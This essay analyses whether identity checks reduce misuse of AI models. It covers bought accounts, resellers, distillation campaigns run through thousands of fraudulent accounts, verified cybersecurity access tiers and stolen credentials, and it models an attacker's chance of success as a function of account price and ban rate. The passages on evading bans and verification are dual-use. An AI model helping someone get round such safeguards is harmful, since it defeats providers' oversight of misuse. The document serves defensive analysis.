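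MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* argues that thirty years of experiments have not shown that real names consistently improve behaviour, and that requiring them could worsen discrimination and harassment. Those harms arise mainly when other users can see the names, so they are a weaker objection to a provider collecting names without displaying them.

Shame can restrain people only if they think they are doing something wrong, or that people they care about would think so. Many petition commenters expected approval. Fear of punishment doesn't depend on either belief, which may be why the Korean rule could have some effect on a political forum, where many of the people insulting the president presumably thought the president deserved it.

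A change in identifiability should also matter more where being identified is likely to have consequences. In Korea, people were being prosecuted for online libel, and the new law had reminded users of this. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* is consistent with this explanation. It compared two popular Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the platform that had adopted it relative to the one that had not. People who post misleading claims about shares risk punishment if the authorities can find them. The study is only indirect support, though, because poor information is not the same as abuse.

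### What carries over to private prompts

Most conversations with a chatbot have no audience, so users have no reputation to protect or approval to gain. This removes the main reason to expect displayed names to improve behaviour, and also the reason Rost and colleagues gave for named people behaving worse. Chatbots that reply in public, such as Grok on X, are an exception. In private conversations, the effect of being identifiable depends on whether users believe the provider knows who they are and would act on that knowledge.

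Several of Suler's causes of disinhibition still apply after a chatbot user's identity has been verified. The user is still invisible, and typing to a machine may feel even more like talking to oneself than writing to a stranger does. A verified customer may therefore ask for things they would never ask a colleague for. Reminders that the provider monitors conversations might restrain such a person more than a document check they completed a year ago.

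The Korean study is the best available guide to the size of the effect, and it suggests a modest one. If the same 28% reduction applied to the hypothetical open service, the number of attackers would fall from 10,000 to about 7,200. But the study measured swearing in forum posts, which is weak evidence about misuse of an AI model. Swearing is often impulsive, and people who ask a chatbot for something nasty out of boredom or anger may resemble the Korean commenters. Such people could well be the majority of those who attempt misuse.

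Professional criminals plan ahead, so in principle they should respond more than casual misusers to a higher chance of punishment. But they can also use somebody else's identity, as the Korean judges pointed out, or work from a country where the police leave them alone. The Cambodian scam workers who told ChatGPT their occupation don't seem to have feared what OpenAI knew about them. An identity check probably lowers m most among casual misusers within reach of the law, and least among the organised groups that do the most damage.

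No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often identified and anonymous chatbot users attempt misuse. The nearest recent work, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), uses real conversations to test whether a provider could recognise people from their prompts alone. This bears on how anonymous users are, but a provider's hidden ability to recognise them would not lower m, because it can't deter users who don't know about it. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists deterring hackers among the expected benefits of Anthropic's identity checks, but this is a forecast. Limiting Grok's image tool to paying users might have provided some evidence, but X added other safeguards within days.

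A provider could run the missing experiment by requiring an identity check for a random half of its new customers. It would have to include people who abandoned the check in its analysis, or it could mistake their departure for better behaviour. It would also need to detect misuse equally well in both halves, which is difficult because linking a verified person's accounts makes their pattern of requests easier to spot. If one unverified user in 10,000 attempted misuse and the check halved that rate, the provider would need about 470,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large consumer service could recruit that many, but the hypothetical verified service has only 10,000 users.

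## How cheap accounts weaken bans, and what verification adds to their price

A ban only briefly interrupts a misuser who can open a new account in two minutes with a new email address, but it may stop one who would need another person's passport. An identity check could therefore reduce misuse a good deal by making bans last, even if it deters few people from trying. In the formula N × m × P, this lowers P, the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds, even if m stays the same.

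### How honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study what happens when people can shed a bad reputation by changing their name. In the model, members of a large population are paired at random in each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gains two points and the cooperator loses one. Players can look up everything a partner has done under that partner's current name, but they can't tell a player who has changed names from a newcomer.

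When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Free name changes undermine this, since a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". A name with a good record is then worth keeping, because anyone who abandons it has to go through the same treatment again.

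They proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average score per round is about

**1 − α/(2 − α)**

compared with almost 1 when names are permanent. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do. It falls on people when they are new, although most of them have done nothing wrong.

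An AI provider could restrict new accounts by giving them low usage limits, or by withholding its riskiest features until an account has a few weeks of ordinary use. But companies competing for customers often give new accounts free credits instead. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that Google offers AI start-ups credits of up to $350,000 and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. Smaller trial credits are also common. If an account costs an attacker 30 cents to create and comes with $100 of free use, the attacker gains $99.70 worth of use from each new account, including those that replace banned ones.

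An entry fee looks simpler than dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can shut out honest poor people. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, so membership is worth about ten points to an honest player. The same amount of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. Cheating once gains a point, so the fee has to hurt a rich player by at least one point and therefore a poor player by at least 100, which no poor player would accept for a membership worth ten.

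### One attacker who looks like many

One participant posing as several is usually called a Sybil attack, a name that comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central operator. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five machines in case some fail or cheat. If one attacker controls all five, the extra copies give no protection.

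Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. If a network requires each participant to complete a task that uses up most of a computer's capacity, an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. Unless everyone has to do the task at the same moment, the attacker can also repeat it for any number of identities, one after another. If existing members vouch for new ones instead, a large enough group of fake members can vouch for more.

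An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it decides who gets an account. But it usually doesn't know who its users are, so it relies on email companies, phone networks or governments to tell them apart. Douceur warned that systems relying on outsiders can become insecure when the outsiders change something. His point about repeated tasks also applies to many websites' sign-up puzzles, because someone who solves one can solve another a minute later. A payment is a better obstacle, since a dollar spent on one account can't be spent on the next.

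### What accounts and verifications sell for

In the most thorough study of the market for fake accounts, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission. They placed repeat orders, typically for 1,000 accounts, and received 121,027 in total. These cost just over $5,000, according to MIT Technology Review (2013). Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents an account, with a median of 4 cents, and sellers filled 90% of orders within three days.

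Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without one. The 56% increase that Thomas and colleagues report is correct but makes email confirmation sound more useful than it was, because another 1.7 cents won't deter an attacker who expects to earn a dollar from an account. The 27 sellers had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam in a typical active month, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts. Large spam businesses of the time took in tens of millions of dollars, so accounts were a minor expense.

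Phone verification added more to the price. Sellers offered Facebook accounts for 10 cents without it and for between 45 cents and $1.50 with it. Thomas and colleagues had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't check whether the Facebook ones were genuine.

More recent figures come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which University of Cambridge researchers built to track the trade in phone verifications. Many platforms text a one-time code to anyone who opens an account, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the team's paper in *Science*, describes how they tracked prices daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They calculated average prices, weighted by stock, from a smaller group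 of vendors whose prices and stock were publicly visible. COTSI's *Methodology* gives the size of that group as five, while the university's account gives it as four.

Prices varied greatly between countries in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
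| Twitter account, no confirmed email | $0.03 | 2012–13 |
| Twitter account, confirmed email | $0.05 | 2012–13 |
| Facebook account, no phone check | $0.10 | 2012–13 |
| Facebook account, phone-verified | $0.45–1.50 | 2012–13 |
| One phone verification, Russia | $0.08 | 2024–25 |
| One phone verification, UK | $0.10 | 2024–25 |
| One phone verification, US | $0.26 | 2024–25 |
| One phone verification, Australia | $3.24 | 2024–25 |
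| One phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | 2024–25 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. This is evidence that verification can raise the price of an identity, here to more than 30 times the British level. But it only helps platforms that require a local number, because attackers will buy the cheapest numbers a service accepts. After Russia recently banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications, but those operating from Russia continued to sell other countries' numbers.

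The average price of a verification across countries was $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and $0.12 on Amazon. It was much higher on WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89). Users of these two apps can see which country a number comes from, so someone running a political campaign needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Prices therefore depend on demand for accounts as well as on how hard accounts are to get, so a rising price isn't proof that a platform's defences have improved.

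Phone checks don't seem to have become a bigger obstacle over time. In 2012–13, Thomas and colleagues saw vendors advertising bulk phone verifications for 10 to 15 cents each, and the recent averages for X and Instagram are no higher. Both sets of prices cover only the verification, so a finished account would cost more. Vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI, according to COTSI, so AI companies face the same market as social networks.

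The advertised price can be misleading if many of the phone numbers sold don't work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer who gets no refunds pays almost five times the advertised price for each successful verification.

Twitter's response to the 2013 study raised the real price of fake accounts while the advertised price barely changed. Using what Thomas and colleagues had learned, Twitter suspended several million accounts, about 95% of those the 27 sellers had registered. The researchers immediately bought 14,067 more, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. The sellers still charged about 4 cents an account, but with only one in ten working, a usable account cost about 40 cents, ten times the advertised price. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch were suspended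 on arrival, so a usable account cost about 9 cents, roughly twice the advertised price.

### From account price to the chance of success

How much these prices matter depends on how long each account lasts. Suppose an attacker keeps making attempts from one account until one succeeds or the provider bans the account. Each attempt succeeds with probability s and, independently, leads to a ban with probability d. Let q be the probability of a success before the ban takes effect.

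The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − d), it fails but the account survives, and the attacker is back at the starting point with the same chance q as before. So q = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)q, and solving for q gives

**q = s/(s + d − sd)**

For k independent accounts, the earlier formula for repeated attempts applies, with accounts in place of attempts:

**P = 1 − (1 − q)^k**

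In an invented example, s is 0.1%, d is 5% and the attacker has $100 to spend. An account then lasts about 20 attempts on average, and q is just under 2%. The attacker can buy 333 accounts at $0.30 each, a plausible price for an account with a phone check, but only two at $50 each, an invented price for an identity that passes a document check.

| Account price | Accounts for $100 | Chance of at least one success (P) |
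|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 333 | 99.9% |
| $1 | 100 | 86% |
| $5 | 20 | 33% |
| $50 | 2 | 3.9% |

The provider's model, filters and moderators are the same in every row. One success takes an average of 51 accounts, which cost about $15 in total at the lowest price and $2,550 at the highest.

When s and d are small, P depends almost entirely on (budget ÷ account price) × (s ÷ d). Doubling the account price therefore protects a service about as well as doubling the chance of a ban or halving the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a provider can choose whichever is easiest. Raising d from 5% to 50% would cut P in the first row from 99.9% to about 49%, but few providers could catch half of all attempts without banning many innocent people.

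A larger budget offsets a higher price. With $10,000, an attacker could buy 200 identities at $50 each and would have a 98% chance of success. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model has up to $30,000, which would buy nearly 600 identities and make success almost certain, if that many were for sale. Both are examples of Friedman and Resnick's rich cheat. Checks at this price would stop an individual with a grudge and only $100, but an organised group would pay for the identities it needed.

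Stronger safeguards lower an attacker's chance of success more than the table suggests. If s were 1 in 100,000, about what Anthropic's best-guarded systems achieved against weapons questions, 333 cheap accounts would give only a 6% chance of success. But an attacker who has already learned a reusable evasion that works half the time has a 95% chance of success with a single account before a ban, so the price of a second account hardly matters. Bans and identity checks therefore work best against people who are still looking for an evasion that works.

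The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the provider learns nothing about the other accounts when it bans one. Attackers may learn from each failure, which would make P higher. The provider may also work out that several accounts have the same owner, which would make P much lower. If the first ban led it to all 333 accounts, the attacker would get only one attempt, and P would drop from 99.9% to 2%. If each ban led it to nine unused accounts, P would be about 48%, the same as if accounts had cost $3 instead of 30 cents.

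### The fraudulent accounts on Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says the purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

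MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says such companies get access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each account it bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000.

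None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with them and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity, but it didn't publish the underlying records.

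Anthropic has since made a larger accusation. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba hadn't replied to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian also rightly said that distillation is common throughout the industry, but that doesn't answer the claim about fake accounts.

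By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies' advisory makes the general accusation more credible, but the counts for Claude still come from Anthropic.

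The formula for P doesn't fit distillation well, because a single request for help with data analysis looks harmless and the model will nearly always answer it. The damage comes from the total number of answers, so it depends on how many each account collects before a ban, which is about 1/d on average. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. If every account had been banned, d would have been about 0.15%, far below the 5% in the invented example.

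Buying 24,000 accounts would cost $7,200 at 30 cents each and $1.2 million at $50 each. A large AI company might still consider the higher price good value for training data. Finding 24,000 people or sets of documents to pass an identity check would probably be harder than paying for them.

### How linking restores the pattern

Spreading work over many accounts hides a pattern that would be obvious in one. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests and correctly flags 2% of the requests in a misuse campaign, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. If one account makes 10,000 requests for the campaign, the system flags about 200. An honest account with as many requests would have about 100 flagged, and almost never more than 140, so the provider can be confident that something is wrong.

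If someone splits the same campaign among 100 accounts, each account makes 100 requests and gets about two flags. The provider can't act on two flags, because 26% of honest accounts with that many requests have two or more. If the provider can link the 100 accounts, it can add up their flags to get the total of 200.

Accounts can sometimes be linked without anyone's legal name. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and worked in step, and that information attached to their requests led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It says similar information from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Kirk describes an AI video company that received more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials in one month this year, all from 251 internet addresses, or more than 400 attempts per address.

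Attackers leave these clues when they are careless or trying to save money, and better-organised attackers leave fewer. Of the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought and left unused, Twitter eventually suspended 57% of those from small sellers on one freelance site but only 5% of those from sellers with their own web shops, who had done more to make their accounts look unrelated. Since the accounts were unused, Twitter probably suspended most of them because they were linked to others that had been used for abuse.

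Verifying identity lets a provider connect a person's second account to their first, even if the device, payment card and writing style have all changed. The provider can then take last year's warnings into account today, and a banned person can't start again with a clean record. Verification doesn't help the provider notice the first suspicious request, but it helps the provider interpret each later one in light of those before it.

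Anthropic used both approaches in response to the distillation campaigns. It built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts and tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories it said fraudsters had exploited most. The June accusation suggests that these measures didn't solve the problem. The alleged Alibaba campaign had about 1,160 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the February case. The comparison is rough because Anthropic hasn't said how long the accounts lasted or how many had passed a verification check.

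### Bought, borrowed and forged identities

The $50 price for an identity in the example is invented, and COTSI's prices can't replace it because they cover phone numbers, not document checks. The actual cost of a verified identity to an attacker depends on who is willing to supply one.

People with no interest in AI can pass a check honestly and then sell the account, which leaves the provider with a genuine name and document for someone who has never used the model. They need to charge only enough to cover their trouble and the risk they think they are taking, which may be very little if they live far from any police force that would pursue them. Even a strict check may therefore add little to the price of an account if it is easy to find poor people willing to go through it.

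Borrowing an identity can cost nothing. A gang of 20 who all verify themselves have 20 accounts to lose, which gives them a 33% chance of success under the invented values of s and d. But an attacker eventually runs out of friends and colleagues, and those who lend their names are at risk if the provider reports the misuse. A forger doesn't need willing lenders, because the name on the document belongs to nobody or to someone who knows nothing about it. The price of an accepted forgery depends on how well the provider checks. If a forgery costs $10 and the provider rejects nine out of ten, each accepted identity costs $100 on average. An attacker may also avoid the check by hijacking the account of a customer who has already passed it.

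Resellers further weaken the link between an account and its user. Kirk, whose employer Okta sells identity products and so benefits from concern about the problem, found AI access on sale at discounts of 70% to 90%. One reseller had nearly 900 active users. If a reseller pays $50 for a verified identity and uses it to serve 100 customers, the identity costs 50 cents per customer, and all 100 people's requests appear to a monitoring system as one person's history. A ban then cuts off all 100, most of whom may have wanted only a cheaper subscription.

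Some people who reach a model through someone else's account may not know which model they are using. In September, Anthropic claimed that Chinese labs had passed their own customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If that is right, stricter checks of the account holders' documents might have exposed the labs, but they wouldn't have identified the customers who wrote the prompts.

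### Proving personhood without giving a name

To make its bans last, a provider needs to know that each user has only one account, but not necessarily who the user is. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to establish the first without the second, which they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. Schemes of this kind are now usually called proof of personhood, or personhood credentials.

They explained the method with an envelope and a sheet of carbon paper. Alice writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. She sends it to an issuer, who checks her signature and confirms that she has not requested a signature before. The issuer signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. Alice can then show the signed letter to a website as proof that she is a real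 person with only one pseudonym there. The website doesn't learn her name, and the issuer doesn't learn her pseudonym. A cryptographic technique called blind signatures does the same electronically.

If a chatbot provider accepted one such credential per person, an attacker with the invented values of s and d would have one account and a 2% chance of success, however large their budget. The provider could link everything the person did on its service and ban them permanently. It couldn't report them to the police by name, so attackers would still fear a ban but not arrest. This anonymity is the credential's main attraction for users who have an embarrassing illness or live under a dangerous government.

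The budget matters again if people can sell their credentials. Anyone who doesn't plan to use the service can sell theirs and lose nothing by it. Personhood credentials therefore share the main weakness of document checks, and may be easier to sell because the seller's name never appears. An issuer could tie the credential to a face or fingerprint and check for a match at every login, but many people who like these credentials for their privacy would object.

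Somebody also has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. Douceur's result implies that this requires a trusted authority, and Friedman and Resnick's issuer has to know everyone's true identity, even though it can't see their pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick acknowledged that the issuer might still guess a pseudonym by seeing who had applied just before it appeared, and suggested that people wait a random period before using theirs. A corrupt or careless issuer could hand out extra credentials, and every service that trusted it would have a Sybil problem again. People without official documents might not get a credential.

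Permanent bans also make mistakes more serious. Today, someone whose appeal against a mistaken ban fails can open another account. If each person had one identifier for life, a wrongly banned person would be locked out for good, and so would someone whose credential was misused by a thief. The issuer could let these people back in by periodically replacing everyone's credential, but that would let attackers back in too. With monthly replacement, the attacker in the example would have 12 accounts a year and a 21% chance of success.

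A similar trade-off applies to how widely a credential counts. Friedman and Resnick imagined a separate identifier for each "arena", which could be a single website or a group of them. If every AI company were its own arena, a person banned by one could move to the next with a clean record. A single arena covering all the companies could make a ban follow that person everywhere, even if the company that imposed it had made a mistake.

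## What verified enterprise access removes and what it leaves

An AI company can check a passport to learn who a customer is, but not what the customer wants a model for. Companies that offer their models' most dangerous abilities to professionals therefore also look at employers, job descriptions and login methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this kind of access for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to fix them or exploit them.

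### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's safeguards block some legitimate security work, such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Customers who pass the checks in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* can use the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer of those blocks. Anthropic revised the programme on 6 October 2026, increasing the number of access levels from one to three.

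| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
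| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Its safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, stay in place.

An individual applicant needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applies through one of its administrators, who supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant must describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, full membership of an industry body or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with suitable certificates and provide a recent work sample or client reference. A company's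 own red team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

Anthropic also sets rules for how approved customers log in. Defense Access customers must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace their API keys, the strings of characters that let their software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will have to stop using long-lived keys and adopt phishing-resistant login, which relies on a credential that employees can't accidentally type into a fake website. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, along with company email accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing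 network traffic and background checks on staff. On Anthropic's developer platform, customers in those tiers must turn off API keys.

Much of this depends on the employer. Anthropic can enforce the rule about keys itself, but it asks customers to attest to the background checks and device controls. It collects details that identify the organisation and the applicant, and an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. In the higher tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application. On a Team plan, however, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who don't work in security.

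In the two higher tiers, every administrator of the customer's account counts towards the cap on users, and if the organisation exceeds the cap, all of its users lose the special access until the number comes back down.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. By mid-April the company was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it preferred objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. The first organisations OpenAI named included Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia (*Accelerating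 the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

For individuals, the identity check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this check, which connects a real person to an account, from the login rule, which makes it harder for somebody else to use that account later.

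In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June. In August, OpenAI announced that from 1 September all individual members would need a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential (a passkey) that can't be copied from it. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but with the standard safeguards. Organisations have a separate process, and since May they have been able to attest that their own login systems resist phishing.

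OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided the Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can now apply only for Blue. Red is for businesses, and OpenAI requires separate approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model. OpenAI reduces refusals by GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, its newest general models, only in the Red tier.

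Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI gives these figures to show how useful the model is to professionals, but they also indicate what a thief would gain from a Red account.

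Suppose a thief sends requests like these, needs only one to be completed, and has a 5% chance of being banned on each attempt. By the formula from the discussion of account prices, s/(s + d − sd), the thief has a 23% chance of succeeding before being banned with the ordinary model and a 99.7% chance with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Bans can do little to prevent the first success in a tier where the model rarely refuses, so the provider has to keep the wrong people out or notice them quickly enough to limit what they do next.

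### What the checks remove

Verified enterprise access excludes casual misusers most easily. A bored person who wants to see whether a chatbot will write malware is unlikely to form a company, recruit certified testers and wait several weeks. Even the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan and an identity document, so a large share of the people who might misuse a free service never get to try.

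The checks also make it much harder to return after a ban. At the price in the earlier example, an attacker could buy 333 phone-verified accounts for $100, but couldn't set up 333 testing firms with recent client references for that amount. If a small firm qualified because of its age, an attacker can't replace it within a week. The protection is weaker against individuals, who need only one acceptable identity, and against people who can find another job at an approved employer.

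Verified enterprise access also makes it clearer who is responsible for misuse. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, which discusses an earlier and simpler check, expected OpenAI to want a way to connect real identities with harmful prompts that got past its safeguards. It also expected the company to tie each developer to one client organisation. A provider that finds misuse then knows which employer to complain to. An employer with 75 approved users has a strong reason to supervise them, because one person's misuse could end the other 74's access. The same risk gives it some reason to hide an incident.

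However, m, the share of users who attempt misuse, is not necessarily lower inside a programme like this than outside it. A model that refuses less is especially attractive to attackers, so the applicants are not a random sample of the public. Suppose 10,000 honest professionals and 20 attackers apply, and the provider rejects 5% of the professionals and 90% of the attackers. Then 9,500 professionals and two attackers get in. Even with such effective vetting, m is about 0.02%, twice the rate that the earlier example assumed for the general public.

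OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the extra checks are not expected to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside the company's other cyber safeguards. The checks can also fail because of the provider's mistakes. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and told their owners to apply again. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or suggest that anyone had misused them.

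### Insiders with good reasons to ask

An insider has passed the identity check and may have a job that makes suspicious requests look normal. In the Zoom study, people with legitimate access wrote most of the posts that called for disrupting meetings. A dishonest penetration tester is harder to spot than a disruptive student, because attacking systems is part of the tester's job.

OpenAI wrote in May that wider access to its cyber models would require more confidence in who is using them, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check only helps establish who the user is. To catch an insider, the provider or employer also has to know which systems the person has permission to attack, and check the model's activity against that list.

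A cap on users reduces the risk at each organisation but not necessarily across the programme. If one approved person in 10,000 is willing to misuse the model, a team of 75 has a 0.75% chance of including at least one such person. A thousand such teams would almost certainly include at least one, and seven or eight on average. The cap might lower the proportion of users willing to misuse the model by forcing employers to leave out people who don't need access, but the total number still depends on how many organisations the provider admits.

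David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, made a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic first offered only to selected organisations. He estimated that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access and thought a leak was bound to happen, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That follows only if insiders are fairly untrustworthy. Among 5,000 people, the chance of at least one leaker would be 39% if one person in 10,000 would leak, and 99% if one in 1,000 would.

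People also change jobs and teams. Forrester recommends that firms define how they grant and revoke employees' access to AI models, which matters more when that access removes safeguards. If an administrator forgets to revoke a former penetration tester's access, a capable and possibly aggrieved person keeps a working account without supervision.

### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

The formula N × m × P leaves out people who hijack honest customers' accounts, because m covers only the legitimate users. If thieves took over one account in 1,000 in a year, the hypothetical verified service with 10,000 named staff would have ten hijackers, compared with one attacker among its legitimate users. The rate is invented, but the example shows how outsiders could become the main threat to a service whose users are nearly all honest.

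A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. It may have fewer safeguards, a large spending limit and a history of security work that makes the thief's requests look routine. If the thief seriously misuses the model, the provider's records will show the name of an innocent employee. Verification can then mislead investigators at first by making them more confident that the employee is responsible.

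Microsoft described an operation of this kind in a lawsuit it filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that a group, which it later called Storm-2139, had used paying customers' stolen credentials to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, members resold the access to others, who used it to make forbidden images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. An amended complaint in February 2025 named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The customers' accounts were in good standing, so stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped the group.

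Hijacking was still a problem in 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the cases involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to enterprise customers. Anthropic gave no count, so the report doesn't show what share of serious misusers are hijackers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing the problem, since it was announcing a monitoring product that it said would help, but Microsoft's case makes it easy to believe that misusers hijack enterprise accounts.

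Replacing keys often limits how long a stolen one works. If a key lasts a year and a thief gets it at a random moment, it will work for another six months on average unless somebody notices. If the customer replaces it every seven days, the average falls to three and a half days. That is still long enough for a fast AI agent to do a lot of damage, and a thief who remains inside the customer's network may be able to steal the next key.

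Anthropic's December rule goes further by ending the use of such keys in Defense Access. Anthropic recommends that customers move to workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own cloud service and receives temporary credentials. This removes the risk that a programmer will accidentally paste a permanent key into the wrong file.

Hardware keys similarly protect people's logins, because a criminal who learns a member's password still can't log in without the physical device. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the setting for someone who claims to have lost a key, and a member who uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours. These rules offer less protection once an attacker controls a computer the member has already logged in on. This helps explain why Anthropic also requires managed devices with malware protection for Specialized Access.

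### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

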